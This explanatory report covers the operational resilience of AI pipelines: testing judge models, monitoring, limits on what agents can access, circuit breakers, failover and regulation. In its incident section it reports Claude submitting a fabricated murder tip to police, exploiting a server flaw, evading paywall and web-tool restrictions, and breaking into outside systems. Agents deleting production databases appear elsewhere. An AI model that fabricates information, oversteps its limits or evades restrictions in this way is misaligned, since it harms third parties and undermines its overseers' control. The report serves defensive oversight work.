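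Testing a judge also takes more hand grading than teams may expect. Suppose 5% of a pipeline's outputs are faulty and the judge catches about 90% of the faults. To measure that 90% to within six points, people need to find about 100 faulty outputs, which means grading about 2,000 outputs chosen at random. Seeding faults is quicker but has the limitations described above. Teams need to measure the judge's false alarms as well. If it wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, more than half of the outputs it flags will be good.

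A judge model can change over time, just like the model it grades, especially if both come from the same supplier. When scores drop, the team can have the judge regrade some old outputs. If it scores them lower than it did the first time, the judge is the more likely cause of the drop.

### A false murder tip and an 81-day delay

Even a company that builds its own models can be slow to notice what they do. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to think up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude submitted a made-up tip, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

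Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. The instructions did not mention forms in general.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic may have known about the tip for some of those 81 days before it called the police.

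Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes the tip, as well as cases in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, which the company has notified.

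Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the cases were found in a review of past activity that began in July. No alarm went off at the time of the tip, probably because nothing had visibly failed. The form was valid and the website accepted it. A daily count of forms submitted to outside websites might have exposed the tip within a day, but setting one up would have required someone to anticipate such submissions, and whoever wrote the instructions had not thought to forbid them.

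Searching old records for such events is also difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a more serious set of cases, in which Claude broke into outside systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a group of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident that happened in January but wasn't discovered until August.

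The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Like seeded faults, the four known incidents tested whether the search could find such cases, though they were not planted on purpose. Four cases make a weak test, since a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. The real uncertainty is greater because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like.

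Since these events, Anthropic has been adjusting its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to Fortune. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another change, a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because the test deliberately gave Claude web access.

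The company has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It could confirm this with seeded cases. If the monitoring caught all of 300 varied and realistic ones, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar cases.

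## Limiting damage and working without the model

Monitoring detects a harmful action only after an agent has taken it. The damage depends on what the agent had access to and whether anyone can undo the action.

### Limits on what an agent can do

The deletions at PocketOS, at Replit and on Alexey Grigorev's course website each took several steps, and ordinary precautions could have interrupted them at different points.

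| Limit | What it would have stopped or reduced | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | PocketOS: a token made for web domains deleting a database | Work halts when a job needs access that nobody foresaw |
| Separate test and production systems | Replit: the agent's access to the live database | Someone has to move each finished change across |
| Confirmation outside the model | PocketOS: the host's immediate acceptance of the deletion request | Minutes per irreversible step, or a night if the approver is asleep |
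| Backups that the same credential cannot delete | PocketOS and Grigorev: the apparent loss of the backups along with the data | Almost none in daily work |
| Staged deployment | Grigorev: one command removing the whole production system | Hours or days per change |
| Rehearsed rollback | PocketOS: a weekend spent rebuilding bookings | A few hours per rehearsal |

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs, through credentials that expire when the job is complete. PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be limited to one environment, such as staging. These levels restrict where a token works. If the web domains at PocketOS belonged to the production system, even a token limited to that system might have been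 able to delete its database.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's own tool server instead. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach. The agent receives a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. It can still misuse the tools it is given, so his claim that it cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

A written rule in the agent's instructions does not replace a confirmation step, as PocketOS found. The Australian guidance advises that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Requiring approval too often is also a mistake. If an agent takes 400 actions a day, approving all of them at 20 seconds each would take a person more than two hours, and she would soon stop reading them. If only four of those actions are irreversible, approving just those would take eight minutes, even at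 two minutes each.

Grigorev approved a deletion he had misunderstood, so a useful confirmation prompt shows facts taken directly from the system, such as the environment's name, the number of records and the time of the last change. A user who sees "Production database, last changed 40 seconds ago" is unlikely to mistake the database for a leftover copy.

Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour undo period, protects data even when the approver is wrong. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The delay requires little more than two days of storage. It can't undo a sent email or a completed payment, or recover data that an agent erases without deleting the database itself.

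Backups need the same protection. At PocketOS, the deletion request also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, although off-site copies survived. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. An organisation that backs up its data only once a day can still lose almost a full day of bookings.

Staged deployment is probably the least effective safeguard against deletions, because an agent with direct access can bypass it. Railway can collect changes for a person to review before they take effect, but the PocketOS agent sent its request directly to the API. Staging is more useful for granting permissions to the agent. An organisation can start an agent with read-only access, then let it change test systems, and allow supervised changes in production only after it has performed well.

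If PocketOS had rehearsed a rollback before the deletion, it would have learned that the newest copy it could find was three months old while it could still make a newer one. The rehearsal would not have prevented the deletion itself. Bain's *Agentic AI governance risk and controls for business leaders* argues that an untested rollback is "not a control". For a pipeline, the rehearsal should cover the instructions, thresholds and model version as well as the code. Restoring old code also doesn't undo what the faulty code has already done. The online shop could remove its faulty refund feature in minutes, but it would still have to find every customer who had received 40 cents.

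A team that can't do everything at once should probably begin with delayed deletion and separate backups, because they barely slow the work and protect against mistakes by people as well as agents.

### When the model stops answering

A hypothetical security centre receives 5,000 alerts a day, or about 208 an hour. Its model closes 80% of them, which leaves about 42 an hour for people. Six analysts are always on duty, and each can handle 10 alerts an hour, for a total of 60.

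When a model call fails, the harness usually tries again, since the fault may last only a moment. Ganglani (2026), in *ChatGPT Down?*, recommends retries with jitter, which means random delays. A common version also lets the delays grow. Before retry number n, the harness waits for a random time between zero and

b × 2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds

With b set to 1, the longest waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, so five retries add at most 31 seconds of waiting. The growing delays give the provider time to recover, and the randomness prevents thousands of programs that failed together from all retrying at the same instant.

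Retries can multiply unnoticed. If the harness makes three attempts and the software library beneath it makes three for each of those, one alert can produce nine calls. Retries can also repeat an action. If the harness sends a payment and the reply is lost, the payment may already have gone through, and a retry could send it again. Giving each request a unique number and reusing that number for its retries lets the receiving program ignore duplicates.

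In a long outage, retrying every alert only wastes time. A circuit breaker is a small program that stops the calls until the service recovers. Microsoft's *Circuit breaker* describes three states, named after an electrical circuit, in which current flows when the circuit is closed. With illustrative settings, it works like this:

1. While the breaker is closed, it passes on every call and counts recent failures.
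2. After five failures within a minute, it opens. The harness stops calling the model and sends alerts straight to the fallback.
3. The breaker waits 60 seconds.
4. It then becomes half-open and lets one trial request through.
5. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes and normal work resumes. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another 60 seconds.

About 625 alerts arrive at the centre during a three-hour outage. With one attempt and five retries each, they would produce 3,750 failed calls. The breaker reduces this to fewer than 200, nearly all of them trial calls, and analysts receive the alerts without delay.

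One successful trial is weak evidence of recovery in a partial outage. If half of all requests are failing, a single trial succeeds half the time, but three in a row all succeed only one time in eight. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* says administrators should also be able to open or close the breaker by hand, such as when a provider announces a fault that has not yet affected their system. It also recommends logging the calls that fail while the breaker is open.

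Work that can wait goes into a queue, ideally in order of urgency. When the model returns, the harness should release the queue gradually, because hundreds of requests at once could exceed the customer's usage limit and cause a second stoppage. Ganglani also recommends bulkheads, which reserve separate capacity for different kinds of work. With bulkheads, a backlog of unwritten reports can't use up the model calls that new alerts need.

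### A breaker that reacts to wrong answers

An ordinary circuit breaker detects errors and delays, so it does not trip when a model promptly dismisses every attack as harmless. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) therefore recommends checking a model's responses for anomalies as well as monitoring its uptime. To trip a breaker, these checks must produce a number that can be compared with a threshold.

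A security centre can use seeded attacks to decide when a circuit breaker should take the model out of use. Suppose the centre inserts 20 a day and the model normally closes two of them by mistake. A breaker that opens when the model closes seven or more in a day would open by chance less than once a year on average. If the miss rate jumped from 10% to 50%, the breaker would open within a day about 94% of the time. But if the rate rose only to 20%, it would open on just 9% of days. The breaker is therefore suited to sudden collapses, and a running total of misses is better for detecting slower declines.

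A day is a long time during an attack, so the centre also needs a faster signal, even a crude one. Its model normally closes about 167 of the 208 alerts that arrive each hour, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than a dozen. If the model closes 198 in an hour, something has probably changed. This signal misses a model that closes the usual number of alerts but chooses the wrong ones.

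When a breaker opens because the model gave wrong answers, the model has to pass a set of cases with known answers before it returns to work, since a prompt reply doesn't show that its answers are right. The centre must also deal with the alerts the model closed since the last good check. Any of these could have been closed wrongly, whereas an ordinary outage leaves a known set of unexamined alerts. A full day of closures is 4,000 alerts. Even after a sound model has returned, the analysts have time for only about 18 extra alerts an hour, so rechecking all of them by hand would take about nine days. In practice, the centre would have to recheck the most serious alerts by hand and give the rest to another model.

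### Switching to a second model

Failover shortens an outage if the backup does not fail along with the main provider. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) overstates the evidence that the September outages had a common cause, but a customer should still ask where its backup runs.

The backup also has to work with the rest of the pipeline. Suppose the harness closes an alert when the model calls it harmless with a confidence of at least 0.9. A score of 0.9 can mean different things from different models. A more cautious backup might reach it on only half of the alerts, which would send 104 an hour to analysts who can handle 60. The analysts can keep up only if the backup closes at least 71% of alerts. A backup that reached 0.9 on 95% of alerts would be more dangerous, because it would close more attacks while the shorter queue made the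 switch look like a success.

The team therefore has to run its fixed set of cases through both models in advance and set a separate threshold for each. The instructions may need changes too, because one model may answer a request with a bare verdict while another writes three paragraphs, which the ticketing program cannot read. The backup may also refuse some security tasks, or the customer's account with the second provider may have a low usage limit. These problems are simple to fix while the main model is still working. Sending the backup a small share of real work every day would reveal most of them and show whether an update to the backup had made the old test results unreliable.

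Thoughtworks considers failover to another model worthwhile in some settings but warns that it is complex, because a company needs a suite of tests for every model it might use. As a simpler option, it suggests another host of the same model. Most of the tuning then carries over, though the customer should still test the new host, since server faults can affect one seller's copy and not another's. A second host doesn't help if the developer or a government withdraws the model.

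### Stopping or continuing unchecked

When a model used as a gate fails, the pipeline can either stop or let work through unchecked. If nobody chooses deliberately in advance, the choice falls to whoever writes the error handling, who may not realise they are making it. For example, the harness that treats a missing verdict as "nothing to report" lets work through unchecked.

A rough rule is to stop when

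cost of delay < chance that the gate would have caught an error × cost of that error

Suppose a model reviews code changes, one change in ten has a serious defect, and the model catches 75% of these. If a defect costs $2,000 to repair after customers encounter it, skipping the review costs an average of 0.1 × 0.75 × $2,000 = $150 per change. Holding an ordinary change for three hours might cost $50, so the team should wait. A spelling correction on a help page carries so little risk that it can go ahead without review. An urgent fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting can't wait, so a person should review it at once.

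The Australian guidance recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person by default when they are uncertain. This is sensible for single cases but not when the whole model fails, because six analysts would then receive 208 alerts an hour. The same guidance also recommends graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some functions when part of it fails. For most pipelines, this means deciding beforehand which work continues, which waits and who may make exceptions.

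### Fallbacks for alerts, code and research

A security centre has to keep working when its model is down, because attacks continue. Its most suitable fallback is a set of severity rules backed by analysts. The rules send the most dangerous kinds of alert to people first, such as a new administrator account or a large download from a payroll server. They automatically close only alerts with a known harmless source, such as the company's own vulnerability scanner. If such rules can close 30% of alerts, a three-hour outage leaves a backlog of about 260. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises using AI to strengthen existing security practices rather than replace them. This is a good reason to maintain the old rules after the model has taken over most of their work, since rules that nobody has updated for two years will probably send analysts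 to the wrong alerts.

Software teams can usually stop for a few hours without much harm. A deployment freeze leaves the running service unchanged and holds new changes until the model returns or a person has reviewed them. Agents may have stopped halfway through a task, so developers should discard unfinished edits or compare them with the last complete version before they resume. A freeze that lasts for weeks would do harm, since security fixes would pile up and developers would have to write and review code by hand. Thoughtworks suggests that if a team's output halves when its coding assistant fails, the team may have poor documentation and onboarding. The online shop's undocumented table of prices in euros, for example, would slow a developer as well as mislead an agent.

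For most research, the best fallback is to pause. Changing models halfway through a study could distort its findings, while finishing a week late would not. If the provider has permanently withdrawn the model, a stored open-weight model lets the work continue. The political scientist should run it on all her posts, including those she has already labelled by hand, and calculate a new correction for each party. Her hand labels remain valid because they don't depend on the model. She should store the software and settings along with the model, and confirm she has access to a machine that can run it.

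### A three-hour outage

If the security centre's model fails for three hours and there is no other fallback, 625 alerts arrive and the six analysts handle 180, which leaves about 445. Once the model returns, the analysts again receive 42 new alerts an hour and can handle 60. That leaves room for about 18 old alerts an hour, so they need roughly 24 hours to clear the backlog.

Each hour without the model therefore takes about eight hours to make up. At 99.5% availability, the model would be down for 3.7 hours in an average month, and catching up would take about 30 hours.

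If the analysts take alerts in order of arrival, an alert that arrives just before the model comes back online waits more than seven hours. At one attack per thousand alerts, the backlog has about a one in three chance of containing an attack. Sorting by severity shortens the wait for alerts that look dangerous, but an alert like the accountant's might not look dangerous.

The estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that analysts work as fast without the model's notes as with them. If the centre's analysts slowed down as much as those in the university trial did without their assistant, they would each handle about six alerts an hour during the outage. The backlog would reach about 510 alerts and take 28 hours to clear.

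The centre can recover faster by calling in reserve staff, giving the backlog to the model when it returns, or both. The model would close about 356 of the 445 alerts and leave 89.

| Reserve analysts called in after the outage | Time to clear all 445 by hand | Time to clear the 89 left by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 2 | 12 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 4 | 7.6 hours | 1.5 hours |
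| 6 | 5.7 hours | 1.1 hours |

Four reserves can clear the backlog by hand within an eight-hour shift. They could be off-duty analysts or IT staff with some security training, as long as their accounts already work. If the model can safely process the backlog, the centre may need no reserves for an outage of this length. It should still arrange for some, because analysts may have to work by hand after a breaker cuts off the model for giving wrong answers.

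In a week without the model, the backlog would grow to about 25,000 alerts. To prevent that, the centre would need 21 analysts on duty at all times. Few centres could find another 15 analysts per shift, so their plan for a long loss of the model has to rely on a tested second model, stricter detection rules or both.

### How often to practise

Filling six analyst posts around the clock takes at least 25 people working 40 hours a week, or about 30 once leave and sickness are included. If the model had one three-hour outage a month, each analyst would be on duty for an outage about once every five months, so real outages are too irregular to be their only practice at working without it.

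If the centre wants every analyst to practise once a quarter, it needs five drills a quarter with six analysts each, or one every two to three weeks. An hour is long enough to find out whether people can log in to the old tools, whether the severity rules still work and who has the authority to close the breaker. The centre needs longer drills less often, perhaps once a year, to test whether the reserves come.

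Drills need not cause much disruption. The model can keep running in the background with its verdicts hidden. After an hour, about 148 alerts are waiting. The centre can then apply the model's verdicts to them, leaving about 30 for the analysts, who clear them in under two hours. The centre can also compare the 60 alerts the analysts handled unaided with the model's hidden verdicts and look into any disagreements.

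Drills also expose mistakes in written instructions. *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service* (McCoy, 2026) cites Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, in which nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error in the previous three years. In 85% of those cases, staff had failed to follow a procedure or the procedure was flawed. McCoy describes an employee who always phones one division before sending a monthly report because its figures sometimes arrive late, though the instructions don't mention the call. He suggests having a colleague work through the revised instructions using a past case in which the figures were late. A security centre could test its instructions the same way, using an old outage and an analyst who was not on duty that day.

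### What the law requires and agencies advise

The strictest rules apply to finance. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers IT services in general, so it can apply to a rented language model when a critical or important function depends on the model.

For such services, Article 28 requires firms to have an exit strategy, a way to leave the supplier without disrupting their business or reducing the quality of service to clients. They must document the exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service to another supplier or back in-house. In the strategy, firms must account for a decline in the supplier's quality as well as its failure, which makes the requirement relevant to a model that still produces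 output but gets worse. *Commission Delegated Regulation* (European Commission, 2024) adds detail on the exit plan and its testing.

Before signing a contract, firms must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already rely on it, or on closely connected suppliers, for other important functions. Two model providers that rent the same data centre might count as closely connected, though the law does not mention this case. Using several suppliers is optional. Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must include a switch to backup systems in the test. The security centre needs to test its analysts far more often than this legal minimum.

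Contracts must also state termination rights and minimum notice periods. Windsurf lost most of its access to Claude with less than five days' notice, and a bank with such a contract would have had firmer grounds to object.

Exit plans may be hard to carry out. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions that large banks had outsourced to external suppliers were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of these, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Both exit routes that firms must plan for under DORA were therefore difficult or impossible for about 78% of the functions. The figures date from the end of 2023, before DORA applied, and cover all kinds of outsourcing.

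Cybersecurity agencies have issued broader, non-binding advice. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is joint guidance by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published on 1 May. It recommends narrow permissions, human approval, rolling agents back to a version known to work, and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. It concludes that organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. For AI in industrial control systems, it refers readers to separate 2025 principles from the US agency CISA.

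The guidance suggests having redundant agents check each other's outputs, and having several agents approve actions of moderate risk. Both measures would be weaker if the agents tend to make the same errors. The guidance also cites little evidence for how much each measure reduces harm.

Australia has since repeated the main points. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand an agent's permissions later. In August, after an agent acted unexpectedly, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review their actions. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a standard for public agencies, calls for kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state.

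### Whether organisations have tested their fallbacks

The available evidence comes almost entirely from surveys, several of them paid for by companies that sell recovery products. They suggest that plans are common and thorough tests are much rarer.

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) surveyed 804 senior decision-makers at large companies that use AI agents. Rubrik, which sells software for undoing agents' mistakes, supported the study. Only 30% of respondents said they had robust, fully tested ways to reverse an agent's actions, and 43% said their recovery processes did not cover all agents or types of incident. 98% reported a disruptive incident involving an agent, a figure so high that the definition of such an incident must have been broad.

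Answers to a survey by Keepit, a backup company, depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Keepit's *New survey highlights gap between perceived AI readiness and tested disaster recovery* (2026) reports that 94% of respondents were confident that their recovery plan covered AI agents. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports from the same research that 52% had doubts about this. These figures total more than 100%, so many respondents must have expressed both confidence and doubt. The answers about actual tests are more informative. About 90% had evaluated large-scale data recovery at least once, but only 32% tested their plans monthly. These tests concern restoring lost data, so a company could pass them all without knowing whether its staff can work without a model.

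Stopping a faulty model quickly may also be difficult. ISACA (2026), a professional association, surveyed 681 people in Europe who work in fields such as IT audit and security. Asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 59% did not know and 21% said within half an hour. Some of those who did not know may have a colleague who could do it quickly, but that doesn't help if the colleague is away.

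IBM (2026), which sells cloud and AI services, surveyed 1,000 senior executives about their suppliers. They reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in the previous two years, and 81% said a seven-day outage at a supplier would still cause severe or critical disruption. Another question found that 71% would have difficulty switching their main AI supplier or model. Yet 73% said their company deliberately used several suppliers, most commonly because business units made independent decisions and regions had different needs. A company whose marketing team uses one model and whose security team uses another has two suppliers, but neither team has a backup until someone has tested its work on the other's model.
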